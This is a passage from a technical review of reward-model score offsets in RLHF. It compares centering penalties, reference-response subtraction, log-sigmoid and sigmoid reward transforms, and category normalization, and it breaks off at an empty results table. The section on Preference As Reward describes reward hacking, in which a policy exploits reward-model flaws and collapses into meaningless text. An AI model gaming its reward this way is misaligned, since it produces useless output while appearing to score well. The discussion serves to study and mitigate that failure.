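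A later test found that BSR had almost no effect on average accuracy. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, trained reward models from a small Gemma model on 80,000 preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench. The plain Bradley–Terry model averaged 72.25 percent and the model with BSR 72.23. The two models scored the same in each of the two chat categories. The BSR model scored slightly higher on safety (78.92 against 77.97) and slightly lower on reasoning (74.40 against 75.41).

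The main subject of that paper is NormBT, a different change to the loss. Xie and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry loss produces larger updates for pairs whose two responses have very different internal states, even when the model's predictions are equally wrong. Reasoning pairs, which may differ by a single logical slip, get the smallest updates. NormBT divides each pair's loss by the distance between the two internal states, relative to a running average. It raised the RewardBench average to 73.57 and reasoning accuracy to 80.71. But the new loss still depends only on score margins, so it doesn't constrain any prompt's offset. Because it gives more weight to categories with similar responses, it could also change the score scale of one category relative to another, but the reported results are accuracies, which don't show whether this happened.

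Evidence on the pair-sum penalty is thinner and less favourable. *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a reward model for prompts that combine images and text. The researchers trained versions on about 200,000 pairs with penalty weights from 0 to 0.1. They report that performance fell on several measures as the weight rose, so they left the penalty out of their final model. They show the decline only in a graph, so it is hard to tell how much a small weight such as 0.01 would reduce accuracy.

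This result is consistent with the algebra, which assumes that the model can shift each prompt's scores freely. A network with shared weights uses part of its capacity to predict the score level of each prompt. At a weight of 0.1, as calculated above, the penalty can also outweigh the preference signal early in training. If some prompts had more than two responses, the penalty would also have compressed the margins. Zhang and colleagues don't separate these explanations.

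Eisenstein and colleagues report average accuracies of 66.7 to 69.2 percent for their helpfulness reward models, depending on model size. All of these models were trained with the penalty, so the figures don't show how much the penalty reduced accuracy.

BSR's good results don't make up for the lack of evidence on the pair-sum penalty, because BSR barely changes prompt offsets. None of these comparisons reports the gap between helpful and harmless scores, and safety accuracy can't replace that measurement because it doesn't depend on offsets. Based on the loss, it is reasonable to predict that the pair-sum penalty would close most of the gap in HH-RLHF, but this hasn't been measured.

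### Current use

TRL, a widely used Hugging Face library for training language models, has a setting that turns on the pair-sum penalty. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling* guide credits the penalty to Eisenstein and colleagues and recommends a coefficient of 0.01, but the setting is off by default. Swift, another training library, has the same setting with a default of 0.

The guide justifies the penalty by saying that it is often preferable for a reward model's scores to average zero, and adds that developers often achieve this by subtracting the average score. Subtraction is the better choice for that purpose because it takes no training and can't affect accuracy. A more recent version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* instead justifies the penalty by saying that adding a constant to all scores doesn't change the preference probabilities, but subtraction would remove such a constant too.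 The penalty is worth its possible drawbacks only for developers who want to center each prompt separately.

*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (Di, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the level of the scores matters. The system trains a language model to write convincing but wrong solutions to mathematics problems, which then serve as rejected examples for training other models. A reward model with the pair-sum penalty scores how convincing each solution is. The system clips this score to between −3.5 and 3.5, rounds it to the nearest of eleven fixed values, and adds it to the total reward only if the answer is wrong. A positive offset on one problem could therefore raise the reward for wrong answers to that problem relative to right ones, even though both answer the same prompt.

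Di and colleagues' reward model reached a pairwise accuracy of 98.89 percent on 14,181 pairs. They credit the penalty with improving the separation between good and bad responses, and cite the model's well-separated score distributions as evidence. Those distributions don't show how the model would have done without the penalty, but the claim is plausible if it refers to scores pooled across problems. If the two scores in every pair have a midpoint of zero and the right answer always scores higher, right answers score above zero and wrong answers below it, so no wrong answer can outscore a right answer to another problem.

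The penalty affects spread less than in the all-pairs case because they sampled several solutions per problem and paired correct ones with incorrect ones. The penalty for a problem is zero if all correct solutions in these pairs share one score and all incorrect ones have its negative. It therefore discourages differences among correct solutions, or among incorrect ones, but not the difference between the two groups. This is better suited to a model meant to recognise errors than to one meant to rank good answers by quality.

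### Scores on new responses

Even when a pair-sum penalty is perfectly satisfied, it sets the zero point only for the kinds of responses in the training data, halfway between the chosen and rejected ones. If a strong language model wrote the responses to helpful prompts and a weak one wrote those to harmless prompts, a score of zero indicates a better response in the first category than in the second.

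An example from Di and colleagues shows how scores can stop being centred on zero. A correct solution scores +3.21 and an ordinary wrong one −3.13, so their midpoint is 0.04. A wrong solution from the model trained to be convincing scores +3.34, and its midpoint with the correct solution is about 3.3. This case is extreme because training had selected for wrong solutions that the reward model overrates, but reinforcement learning always favours responses with higher scores. In one of the RLOO runs by Hong and colleagues, the average score under the BSR reward model rose from below zero to about 1 as the policy improved. If helpful responses improve faster than harmless ones, a gap between the category means can reopen during training.

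The penalty was originally meant for combining several reward models, which requires only that the models share a zero point, not that the zero point reflect quality. Models trained on the same pairs with the same penalty have roughly the same zero point on those pairs, but they can still disagree on new responses. When Eisenstein and colleagues used two reward models with different pretraining seeds to pick the best of 16 responses, the models chose different responses more than half the time. Centering would not remove this disagreement, because offsets don't affect best-of-n sampling.

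## Subtracting the score of a reference response

A centering penalty changes the reward model's weights, and can change its margins along with its offsets. Developers can avoid this by leaving the reward model alone and correcting its scores afterwards. In reference centering, they also score a reference, which is another response to the same prompt, and subtract its score:

r̃(x, y) = r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref).

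The prompt offset c(x) appears in both terms, so it cancels exactly. Subtracting the reference score also preserves the margin between any two responses to a prompt, because both scores change by the same amount. A scale factor doesn't cancel, so if a reward model doubled all its scores for one category, the centered scores for that category would double as well.

The centered score is the margin between a response and the reference, so for every prompt it gives the log-odds that an annotator would prefer the response to the reference. If the rejected response in each HH-RLHF pair serves as the reference, the average chosen response scores 0.87 on helpful prompts and 1.08 on harmless ones, compared with raw scores of −1.39 and −4.15. The difference between the categories falls from 2.76 to 0.21, and the remaining 0.21 is the difference in scale.

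### One constant for every prompt

An early version of the idea subtracted a single constant from every score. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a reward model on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. After training, they shifted its scores so that the reference summaries, written by the posters, averaged zero. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, applied the same shift using answers written by hired labelers, on the grounds that the loss doesn't change when all the scores shift by the same amount.

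Both papers subtract a single number, the average reference score over the whole dataset. This moves every category by the same amount, as the batch penalty in the previous section does, so it would leave the gap between the helpful and harmless midpoints in HH-RLHF at 2.87.

This limitation matters less for a model that only summarizes Reddit posts than for InstructGPT, whose prompts ranged from story writing to question answering and extraction. InstructGPT's demonstrations could score zero on average while those for one kind of task scored well above zero and those for another well below. Stiennon and colleagues could have made the stronger correction, since every post came with its own reference summary, by subtracting that summary's score from the scores of other summaries of the same post.

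### One reference for each prompt

Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGLM-RLHF*, used this method for the chatbot ChatGLM, partly because of category gaps. They plotted the reward model's scores on several tasks and found large differences within and between tasks. They concluded that a high score doesn't reliably indicate a good response unless you also consider the prompt and the task. The differences appeared even though they had trained the reward model with a penalty on the squares of both scores in each pair. That penalty equals 2s² + m²/2, where s is the midpoint and m the margin, so it pushes both toward zero.

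Hou and colleagues generated one reference response per prompt before reinforcement learning, then subtracted its score from the score of the policy's response to get the reward. At the start of training, the policy's responses come from almost the same distribution as the references, so the average reward starts near zero on every task. They found training stable enough to drop the usual normalization of rewards and advantages.

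They also trained their 32-billion-parameter model with and without the reference, keeping the other settings the same. The reward rose similarly in both runs, as one would expect if the offset doesn't affect the best policy under a KL penalty. They report that the run without a reference stayed much closer to the starting policy. If this is correct, it counts against centering, which led to a larger KL divergence for the same improvement. But they describe the result as "expected", so they may have swapped the two labels.

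Before training, Hou and colleagues also sampled several responses to each prompt and dropped the prompt if the variance of the responses' scores fell below a fixed limit. Subtracting a reference score doesn't change this variance. If the reward model spreads its scores less widely on harmlessness prompts than on helpfulness prompts, the filter will remove more of the harmlessness prompts, with or without centering.

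### The log-sigmoid-centered transformation

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues use a reference as part of a larger change to the reward. They begin with the policy they would like to end up with. Suppose each response is either good or not, and write P(good | x, y) for the probability that response y to prompt x is good. A natural target is the starting policy restricted to good responses. By Bayes' rule, its probabilities are proportional to π₀(y|x) · P(good | x, y). An exponent lets developers choose how strongly to favour good responses:

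π_target(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · P(good | x, y)^(1/β).

As shown earlier, the best policy for a reward u(x, y) is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(u(x, y)/β), so the two policies match if u is the logarithm of P(good | x, y).

It remains to say what "good" means. Wang and colleagues call a response good if an annotator would prefer it to a chosen reference. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of that directly, as σ of the margin between them, so the reward becomes

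u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)),

where r_ref(x) is the reference's score. They name this the log-sigmoid-centered (LSC) transformation. Its slope is 0.88 for a response two points below the reference, 0.5 at the reference and 0.12 two points above it. Training therefore pushes hard to improve poor responses and has little reason to improve good ones further.

In the earlier example, two responses beat the reference 99 and 99.9 percent of the time. At β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second against the first by about 10, while training on transformed scores multiplies them by only 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01.

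A second example combines two properties, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, each with its own reward model. Response A beats the reference 90 percent of the time on both. Response B does so 99 percent of the time on one property and 45 percent on the other. The raw scores relative to the references add up to log 9 + log 9 for A and log 99 + log(0.45/0.55) for B. Both sums equal log 81, so training on the sum favours neither response. The transformed scores add up to log(0.9 × 0.9) for A and log(0.99 × 0.45) for B, so training on them multiplies the odds of A against B by 0.81/0.4455, or about 1.8.

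Adding the transformed scores amounts to asking for a response that is good on both properties at once, if the judgements on the two properties are independent for a given prompt and response. The log-sigmoid transform requires centering the scores on a reference response, whereas a plain sum of raw scores does not, because the offsets cancel.

### Choosing the reference for LSC

For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that" as reference responses, because they considered such a refusal good enough. A refusal isn't a good answer to a request for help, so for helpfulness they estimated the 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores on each prompt. They sampled 64 responses per prompt, scored them, and trained two models to predict the mean and the standard deviation of these scores from the prompt alone. They assumed the scores were normally distributed,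 which puts the 85th percentile 1.04 predicted standard deviations above the predicted mean.

If the reference score is predicted, the offset may not cancel completely. The score of an actual response contains the full offset, but the prediction model may have learned only part of it. If the model underestimates the mean for an unusual prompt by one point, every centered score for that prompt will be one point too high.

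Subtracting a high percentile can also turn a difference in scale into a difference in level. Suppose the starting policy's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 in one category and 1 in another. Relative to the 85th percentile, its average response scores −0.52 in the first and −1.04 in the second. If the mean were subtracted instead, the average response would score zero in both.

### Centering and log-sigmoid apart

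Wang and colleagues trained two reward models with 220 million parameters each, one on the helpfulness data in HH-RLHF and one on the harmlessness data. They used half of each training set for the reward model and the other half for reinforcement learning. The policy was a small version of Google's PaLM 2, which they trained with PPO for 20,000 steps at several KL weights, using either raw or transformed scores.

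They evaluated the results with a prompted PaLM 2 model and with a larger reward model, which they had trained on the same preferences but not used as the reward. In both evaluations, policies trained on transformed scores won more often against the starting policy at every KL distance. Of two policies compared at similar distances, the one trained on transformed scores produced fewer responses with very low scores and fewer with very high ones. Training on transformed scores also made policies less likely to format answers as lists or tell people to consult a professional, two habits that the reward models score too highly.

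The researchers combined helpfulness and harmlessness scores in two ways, by summing the transformed scores and by taking weighted sums of the raw scores, with nine different weights. They counted a response as a win if it beat the starting policy's median on both properties. The transformed sum did better in both PPO and best-of-n sampling. With a single reward model, the transformation can't affect best-of-n because it keeps the scores in the same order, so the improvement in best-of-n must come from how the two scores combine.

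In an ablation on the helpfulness task, centering without the log-sigmoid curve gave the same results as raw scores. The curve without centering, which uses zero as the reference for every prompt, gave worse results. Wang and colleagues explain that a reference far above the actual scores leaves the curve almost straight, so it does nothing, while one far below them flattens the reward before the policy has improved. Because of the prompt offset, a fixed reference of zero can be too high for some prompts and too low for others.

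For example, shifting all HH-RLHF scores by the same constant can put the midpoints at +1.43 for helpful pairs and −1.43 for harmless ones. The slope of log σ is then 0.19 at the helpful midpoint and 0.81 at the harmless one, so the same small difference between two responses counts about four times as much on a harmless prompt. Subtracting a separate reference score for each prompt prevents an otherwise unimportant offset between the categories from becoming a large difference in scale.

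These experiments didn't test that case, however, because no reward model had to score two categories at different levels. Each property had its own reward model, and the combined PPO runs used only prompts from the helpfulness data.

### Contrastive rewards

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, kept the subtraction and left out the curve. Before training, they sample k responses to each prompt from the starting policy. The reward for a new response is

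r(x, y) − (1/k) Σ r(x, y_j), with the sum running over the k references.

They argue that this makes training more robust to errors in the reward model. In their analysis, scores are 0 or 1, and the reward model gives a 1 to a bad response with probability c₀ and a 0 to a good one with probability c₁. They show that the expected reward after subtraction contains the factor 1 − c₀ − c₁, so prompts on which the reward model is unreliable have less influence. However, the expected raw score already contains this factor. If the policy gives a good response with probability p, that score is c₀ + (1 − c₀ − c₁)p, so increasing p raises the expected score less when the reward model is unreliable, even without the subtraction.

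Their implementation differs from standard PPO in two more ways. They stopped dividing rewards by their running standard deviation because it kept growing and shrank the rewards. To restore the size of the centered reward, they multiply it by a factor λ, the running mean of the raw scores divided by the running mean of the centered ones.

This factor reintroduces the offset. Suppose the raw scores average 2 and the centered scores average 0.5, so that λ is 4. If every raw score were 10 points higher, the centered scores would be the same, but λ would be 24, which has the same effect as dividing the KL weight by six. For a reward model whose scores are negative on average, like the HH-RLHF baseline, λ would be negative once the policy scored higher than its references on average, and the formula would reward worse responses.

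The main experiments used Llama 7B on three datasets, with five reference responses per prompt. The HH-RLHF run is the most relevant because it used the same reward model and policy for both helpful and harmless prompts. GPT-4 judged about 100 validation prompts of each kind, and human annotators decided the cases where it declared a tie or changed its answer when the responses were swapped. On harmless prompts, contrastive rewards beat ordinary PPO in 32.4 percent of comparisons and lost in 14.7 percent. On helpful prompts, the paper gives two sets of figures, with 58 percent wins and 35 percent losses in one table, and 48 percent wins and 29.5 percent losses in another.

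Both categories improved, but the sample is too small to show whether one gained more. The 17.7-point lead on harmless prompts has a margin of error of about 13 points. The size of the benefit depended on the automatic judge. On 500 HH-RLHF prompts, the contrastive policy's responses won 54.4 percent of comparisons with ordinary PPO's under one public reward model and 77.2 percent under another.

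In a separate test, Mistral-7B scored 6.90 on the conversation benchmark MT-Bench with contrastive rewards and 6.88 with ordinary PPO. The share of successful attacks on RED-EVAL, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, fell from 11.6 to 4.3 percent.

Shen and colleagues also report that the method helped most on difficult prompts, which they identify by the low average scores of the reference responses. A low average could mean that the starting policy answers the prompt badly, but it could equally mean that the prompt has a low offset. The experiment has no measure of quality that is comparable across prompts, so it can't show which explanation is right.

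It is hard to attribute any of these gains to centering. A fixed reference can reduce noise while PPO's baseline network is still learning the offsets. It can also add noise at first, because Shen and colleagues initialized that network from the reward model, so its predictions may have started near the raw scores rather than the centered ones. But the two changes to the size of the reward alter the balance between reward and KL penalty throughout training. An experiment with the same λ schedule and no references would have separated these effects.

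### Preference As Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replaced the log-sigmoid curve with the sigmoid itself. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), uses

(1/M) Σ σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_m)), with the sum running over M references.

Each term is the probability, according to the reward model, that the response beats one reference. PAR's reward is the average of these probabilities, so it lies between 0 and 1, while LSC has an upper limit but no lower one. For a response five points below the reference, LSC has a slope of 0.99 and PAR a slope of 0.007, so making a very poor response slightly better barely raises its reward under PAR.

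The aim is to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting flaws in the reward model. Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback and compared several ways of transforming the reward. They used DeepSeek-V3 to judge the results. The AlpacaEval figures are length-corrected win rates against the starting policy, so the starting policy scores 50 percent.

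| Reward | Reference for each prompt | Limits | AlpacaEval 2.0, % | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, no PPO | – | – | 50.0 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | No | None | 0.1 | 1.93 |
| Running mean subtracted, then divided by running standard deviation | No | None | 0.03 | 1.51 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | No | Moving | 0.0 | 1.26 |
| Rescaled to 0–1 by running minimum and maximum | No | 0 and 1 | 67.0 | 4.88 |
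| LSC | Yes | Upper only | 47.6 | 4.82 |
| PAR | Yes | 0 and 1 | 70.8 | 5.06 |

Training on raw scores made the policy collapse. In one case, it answered a request for presentation slides with meaningless strings of technical words. Rescaling the scores to between 0 and 1 prevented the collapse without any reference responses and came within four points of PAR, so most of PAR's advantage over raw scores seems to come from limiting the reward. Clipping also limits the reward, but its limits follow the running mean and therefore rise with the scores. Two simpler restrictions, raising the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1 and capping the raw score, each improved the win rate too.

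The reference does matter when the reward is passed through a nonlinear function. Fu and colleagues found that σ(r) without a reference did substantially worse than PAR, which uses one, and the same was true of tanh, another S-shaped function. This agrees with the LSC ablation. The sigmoid is steepest at zero, and subtracting the reference score places each prompt's early responses near there. Without the reference, the prompt's offset could place them on a flat part of the curve.

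The comparison doesn't include a reward that uses references without a curve, as contrastive rewards do. The closest substitute is the LSC ablation, in which centering alone made no difference. However, Wang and colleagues used KL weights of at least 0.088 for raw helpfulness scores, while Fu and colleagues used 0.005. The weights aren't strictly comparable because the reward models may have different scales, but the difference could help explain why LSC did worse than the starting policy on AlpacaEval in this comparison and better than raw scores in the original experiments.

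Further runs used the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, with four base models and several training algorithms. In PPO, raw scores led to collapse or decline for three of the four models, while PAR didn't. Both rewards worked for the fourth, Qwen3-4B. The effects were smaller under GRPO. The win rate of Llama-3.1-8B fell from about 68 to 52 percent with raw scores and ended near 62 percent with PAR, while Qwen3-4B reached 84 percent with raw scores and 81 percent with PAR. GRPO already cancels any amount added equally to the scores of all responses to a prompt, so these differences must come from PAR's curve.

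Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little for the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit is that the policy stays good for longer, so developers don't have to stop training at exactly the right moment. The experiments didn't test whether PAR also makes helpful and harmless scores comparable.

PAR reduces differences in scale, which centering alone can't do. If a response scores 1 above its reference in one category and 10 above in another, the centered rewards differ by a factor of ten. Under PAR, the reward exceeds the even-chance value of 0.5 by 0.23 in the first category and 0.50 in the second, a factor of 2.2.

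*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) replaces each score with the probability that a fresh response to the same prompt would score lower. Stretching or shifting all the scores for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so developers can subtract the same penalty for waiting time on every task. With many references and a very wide score scale, PAR approaches the same quantity, because each sigmoid becomes a step from 0 to 1. The drawback resembles that of GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, even one whose responses are all nearly equal in quality.

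### Number and source of references

The score of a single reference depends partly on which response happens to be chosen. If the scores of responses to one prompt have variance σ², a baseline that averages the scores of m independent references has variance σ²/m. With a standard deviation of 0.5 within each prompt, the baseline's standard error is 0.5 with one reference, 0.22 with five and 0.16 with ten.

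One reference per prompt is enough to measure or remove a category gap, because the errors average out over many prompts. With 1,000 prompts, independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 change the category mean by about 0.016. Comparing individual prompts is harder. Centering removes V, the variance of the prompts' mean scores, but adds σ²/m, where m is the number of references per prompt. If σ²/m is larger than V, the prompts' levels vary more after centering than before.

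Whether one reference is enough depends on the share of score variance that lies between prompts, which Modrzejewski and Radzikowski put at 34 to 64 percent. At 34 percent, V is about 0.52σ². A single reference would nearly double the variance between prompts, and two would leave it almost unchanged. At 64 percent, V is 1.78σ², and a single reference would cut it by 44 percent.

In reinforcement learning, an error in a fixed reference's score shifts the rewards of all responses to a prompt equally, so it doesn't affect the best policy unless the reward also passes through a nonlinear function. PAR uses such a function, but Fu and colleagues still found similar results with one to ten references. Shen and colleagues report better results with more references. On HH-RLHF, their method's win rate over PPO according to one automatic judge was 49.2 percent with one reference, 52.4 with three and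 54.4 with five. With 500 prompts per comparison, chance could explain this trend, and on their safety dataset the rate stayed between 51.4 and 51.8 percent.

All responses to a prompt should share the same references. If developers draw fresh references for each response, the difference between two centered scores is the true margin plus noise of variance 2σ²/m. With σ = 0.5, one reference per response and normally distributed noise, two responses end up in the wrong order about 8 percent of the time when the true margin is 1, and about 24 percent of the time when it is 0.5. Hou et al. and Shen et al. avoid this by generating the references before training, and in the GRPO version of PAR, all five responses in a group share the same references.

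RLOO subtracts the mean score of the other responses in the group from each response's score. This baseline differs between responses, but subtracting it preserves their order, because for K responses the centered score is K/(K − 1) times the difference between the response's score and the mean of the whole group.

The source of the references determines what a score of zero means. If they come from the starting policy, zero means "as good as before training". If that policy wrote excellent recipes but gave poor legal advice, zero would mark a much higher standard for recipes than for legal advice. Using a fixed text as the reference can make the standard even less consistent. A canned refusal is close to the best response to a request for help stalking someone, so most other responses would score below zero, but it is close to the worst response to a request for a packing list, so nearly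 all others would score above zero. Using the refusal for both categories would create a new gap between their scores, even though the subtraction had cancelled every prompt offset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, whose selection tests a later section covers, also found that results depended on which model wrote the references.

### Accuracy after centering

Reference centering can't change pairwise accuracy as long as both responses in a pair share a baseline, because the baseline cancels from the margin, just as a prompt offset does. This holds even if the baseline is a random number or the length of the prompt in letters, either of which could make comparisons between prompts much worse. Unchanged accuracy therefore confirms that the developers subtracted the same number from both scores, but it doesn't show that scores for different prompts have become comparable. Accuracy is worth measuring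 for a training penalty, however, because the penalty can change the margins.

Subtracting a reference score can also shrink the gap between categories through arithmetic alone. If the same model writes the references and the responses being tested, the average centered score is zero for every prompt, apart from sampling error. The gap in means therefore closes whether the original offsets were by-products of training or reflected real differences in quality. To tell which, developers need information from outside the reward model, such as human ratings on a scale that applies across prompts.

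## Normalizing scores by category or prompt template

Reference centering needs at least one extra response for every prompt. When the main problem is a gap between whole categories, developers can correct each category with two numbers. Category normalization replaces a score r in category c with

z = (r − μ_c) / σ_c,

where μ_c is the category's mean score and σ_c its standard deviation. A related method trains the reward model to predict the level of each prompt's scores, which removes the need for category labels.

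### Equal means and equal spreads

In HH-RLHF, the means are −1.83 for the helpful pairs and −4.69 for the harmless ones. The standard deviations in this table are assumed values, used only to show the arithmetic.

| Part of HH-RLHF | Mean | Standard deviation (assumed) | Chosen, normalized | Rejected, normalized | Margin, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | −1.83 | 1.5 | 0.29 | −0.29 | 0.58 |
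| Harmless | −4.69 | 2.0 | 0.27 | −0.27 | 0.54 |

Normalization makes the category means equal and gives each category a standard deviation of 1, but the margins still differ. The harmless margin was 24 percent wider than the helpful one and is now 7 percent narrower, because σ_c reflects how much score levels vary between prompts as well as the score scale.

Dividing scores by their category's total standard deviation can create a difference in scale where none existed. Suppose that scores in categories A and B both vary around each prompt's mean with a standard deviation of 0.5, but the prompt means have a standard deviation of 0.5 in A and 2 in B. The total standard deviations are then 0.71 and 2.06, so after division the within-prompt standard deviation is 0.71 in A and 0.24 in B. Training under a KL penalty would therefore optimize B much less strongly than A.

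Developers who want equal score scales should therefore divide by the typical within-prompt deviation. *GoLongRL* does this for nine kinds of task with rule-based rewards. It subtracts each prompt's mean reward, then divides by the root mean square of the within-prompt standard deviations for that task. To measure the remaining imbalance, it computes the average size of the advantages for each task, then the coefficient of variation of those averages, which is zero when all tasks are equal. The coefficient was 0.54 with no division, 0.34 with GRPO's division by each prompt's own deviation, and 0.18 with the task-level divisor.

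Category normalization also does not remove differences in offset between prompts within a category. If 34 to 64 percent of a category's score variance lies between prompts, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate for HelpSteer2 as a whole, the levels of two random prompts will typically still differ by 0.7 to 0.9 standard deviations after normalization. They also split the prompts in half by topic in two different ways, and each time the mean scores of the halves differed by less than 0.15 standard deviations. A gap of that size accounts for about half a percent of the variance, so normalizing by those halves would change very little, though narrower topics could differ more.

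### Estimating the mean and standard deviation

Developers can compute μ_c and σ_c from preference pairs or from the policy's own samples. As with reference responses, the choice determines what a score of zero means, and it matters which model wrote the responses. *CHARM* (2025) finds that reward models score some language models' responses higher than human preferences justify. If one of those models wrote the samples for a single category, μ_c would be too high there, and other models' responses in that category would get normalized scores that are too low.

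Developers can also estimate the statistics once and keep them fixed. *CSPF* (2026), which combines several reward models, does this with each model's mean and standard deviation, calculated from the target domain's training data. A given response then keeps the same score throughout training, but a gap between categories can reopen, as it can with a centering penalty. With the numbers above, a rise of 1.5 points in the helpful scores alone would open a gap of one standard deviation.

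Re-estimating the statistics keeps the means equal but hides progress, because the average normalized reward is always zero. It can also change the size of the training updates. If the policy's responses become more alike and σ_c halves, for example, the normalized rewards double. *QwenLong-L1.5* (2025) re-estimates its divisor in every batch, using the standard deviation of all rewards for the same task. The paper reports that this divisor is generally larger than GRPO's, which may be because it includes differences between prompts, and credits the larger divisor with preventing excessive updates.

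Batch statistics are unreliable for rare categories. The smallest tasks in the *GoLongRL* dataset have only 120 examples each, out of 22,965. About half of all random batches of 128 prompts would contain no prompt from a given one of these tasks, and most of the others would contain only one. *QwenLong-L1.5* reduces this problem by balancing the tasks in each batch.

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which trains software agents, uses even smaller groups. It normalizes scores among attempts at the same task with the same outcome. An attempt alone in its group gets a reward of zero. In a group of two, the formula gives about +0.71 and −0.71 regardless of how far apart the scores were. A small constant in the divisor prevents division by zero when the scores are identical, and *CSPF* sets a minimum divisor for the same reason.

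Large categories can have a similar problem if their score differences are mostly noise, because dividing by the standard deviation then amplifies that noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* argues this for responses to one prompt. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 in two categories, while true quality has a standard deviation of 0.1 in the first and 1 in the second. After normalization, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.95 in the first category and 0.29 in the second.

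### Ambiguous and mistaken labels

A question about disposing of old medication could belong to either the helpful or the harmless category. With the statistics in the table, a response with a raw score of −3 gets −0.78 under the helpful label and +0.85 under the harmless one, a difference of 1.6, almost three times the normalized margin. Weighting the two results by a classifier's probabilities would avoid a sudden jump, but the score would still depend on the classifier.

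Mislabelled prompts can also distort pooled selection. If a classifier labels a helpful prompt as harmless, an average response to it scores +1.43, far above the average chosen response in either category.

Normalizing preserves the ranking of a prompt's responses as long as they all get the same μ_c and σ_c. The mean cancels from the margin, as a reference score does, and dividing by a positive σ_c keeps the margin's sign. The ranking can change if the category label depends on the response. For example, a classifier that reads the whole exchange might put a refusal scored −3.5 in the harmless category and a direct answer scored −2.5 in the helpful one. The normalized scores are then 0.60 for the refusal and −0.45 for the answer, which reverses their order.

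Sometimes developers want a correction to change how responses to the same prompt are ranked. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) estimates a bias from a local average of scores and subtracts it. When the bias is a preference for long answers, a long and a short response to the same prompt get different corrections. The paper reports that the corrected rankings agreed better with human preferences.

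### Llama 2's combined scores

Meta trained the chat models described in *Llama 2* (2023) with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. During PPO, a response got the safety score if its prompt was tagged as potentially unsafe or if its safety score was below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. All other responses got the helpfulness score. On Meta's test set, 89 percent of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, and the threshold caught 55 percent of unsafe responses.

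The threshold applies to each response, so the combined scores for two responses to the same prompt can come from different reward models. For example, an untagged prompt might have one response that scores 0.14 for safety and another that scores 0.16 for safety and 0.05 for helpfulness. Their combined scores are 0.14 and 0.05, so the slightly safer response ranks lower.

Meta's researchers then converted the combined scores from the 0–1 scale to an unbounded one and whitened them, which usually means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. They found whitening important for stability and for balancing the reward against the KL penalty. But whitening the combined scores shifts and scales the safety and helpfulness scores by the same amounts. If the safety scores averaged 2 points below the helpfulness scores and the overall standard deviation was 2, the safety scores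 would still average one standard deviation lower after whitening. Whitening the two sets separately would have equalized their means.

### Prompt Bias Calibration

Wang, Shi and colleagues avoid category labels by training the reward model to predict the level of its own scores. They argue that the offset depends on both the prompt and the usual format of the responses. If every training response to a request for an academic paper has the format of one, the reward model may attach an offset to that format. A policy asked for a short brief could then score higher by writing a paper on the same topic.

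Their method, Prompt Bias Calibration (PBC), adds a second linear layer to the reward model. The usual layer reads the internal state at the end of the response and gives the score r. The new one reads the state at the last token of the prompt and gives an estimate C of the prompt's level. During training, they add this term to the Bradley–Terry loss:

η_c[(r⁺ − C)² + (r⁻ − C)²].

During PPO, the reward is r − C. The extra layer costs almost nothing to run, and the method needs no reference responses.

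In terms of the midpoint s and the margin m, the added term equals

η_c[2(s − C)² + m²/2].

The squared difference between s and C trains the new layer to predict the midpoint, while the m² term shrinks the margin. If C equals the midpoint and the preference is unanimous, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 3.4 for η_c = 0.01, 2.1 for 0.05 and 1.6 for 0.1. The loss does not fix the level of the raw scores, because adding the same amount to r and C leaves it unchanged.

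The model processes text from left to right, so its state at the end of the prompt contains no information about the response, and every response to a prompt gets the same C. Subtracting C can therefore close a gap in scores between requests for papers and requests for briefs, but it can't correct the format error that motivated the method, which arises between responses to one prompt. Any reduction in that error must come from the retrained scores.

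The published examples do include such improvements. For the advertising prompt described earlier, the model with PBC ranks the advertisement (−4.19) above the tech article (−5.76), reversing the ordinary model's order. But the ordinary model ranks the tech article first in only two of the three examples. In the third, a request for a journal entry about the night sky, it ranks the tech article last.

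To measure category gaps, Wang, Shi and colleagues built a dataset of 50,000 prompt–response pairs in 20 format categories. The ordinary reward model scored tech articles far above the other formats. PBC brought the tech article scores closer to the rest and reduced the variation between category means. This is the most direct before-and-after evidence for this kind of correction, but the results appear only in a graph and don't show how much of the reduction came from the smaller margins.

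PBC can also be combined with ODIN, an earlier method that splits the score into a quality part and a length part. ODIN trains the length part to correlate with response length and the quality part not to. Correlations computed across prompts can mix the effects of length and category. Poems are short, for example, so a low offset for poetry could look like a penalty for brevity. The combined method, LPBC, predicts a separate offset for each part and subtracts it before computing the correlations.

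Wang, Shi and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-2-7B on about 76,000 preference pairs, then used each to train a policy with PPO. The table's first five result columns describe the policies, and the last two give the reward models' pairwise accuracy on RewardBench, in percent. MMLU tests knowledge, DROP tests reading comprehension, BBH tests reasoning, and TruthfulQA tests truthfulness.

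| Reward model | MMLU | DROP | BBH | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench | Chat pairs | Safety pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
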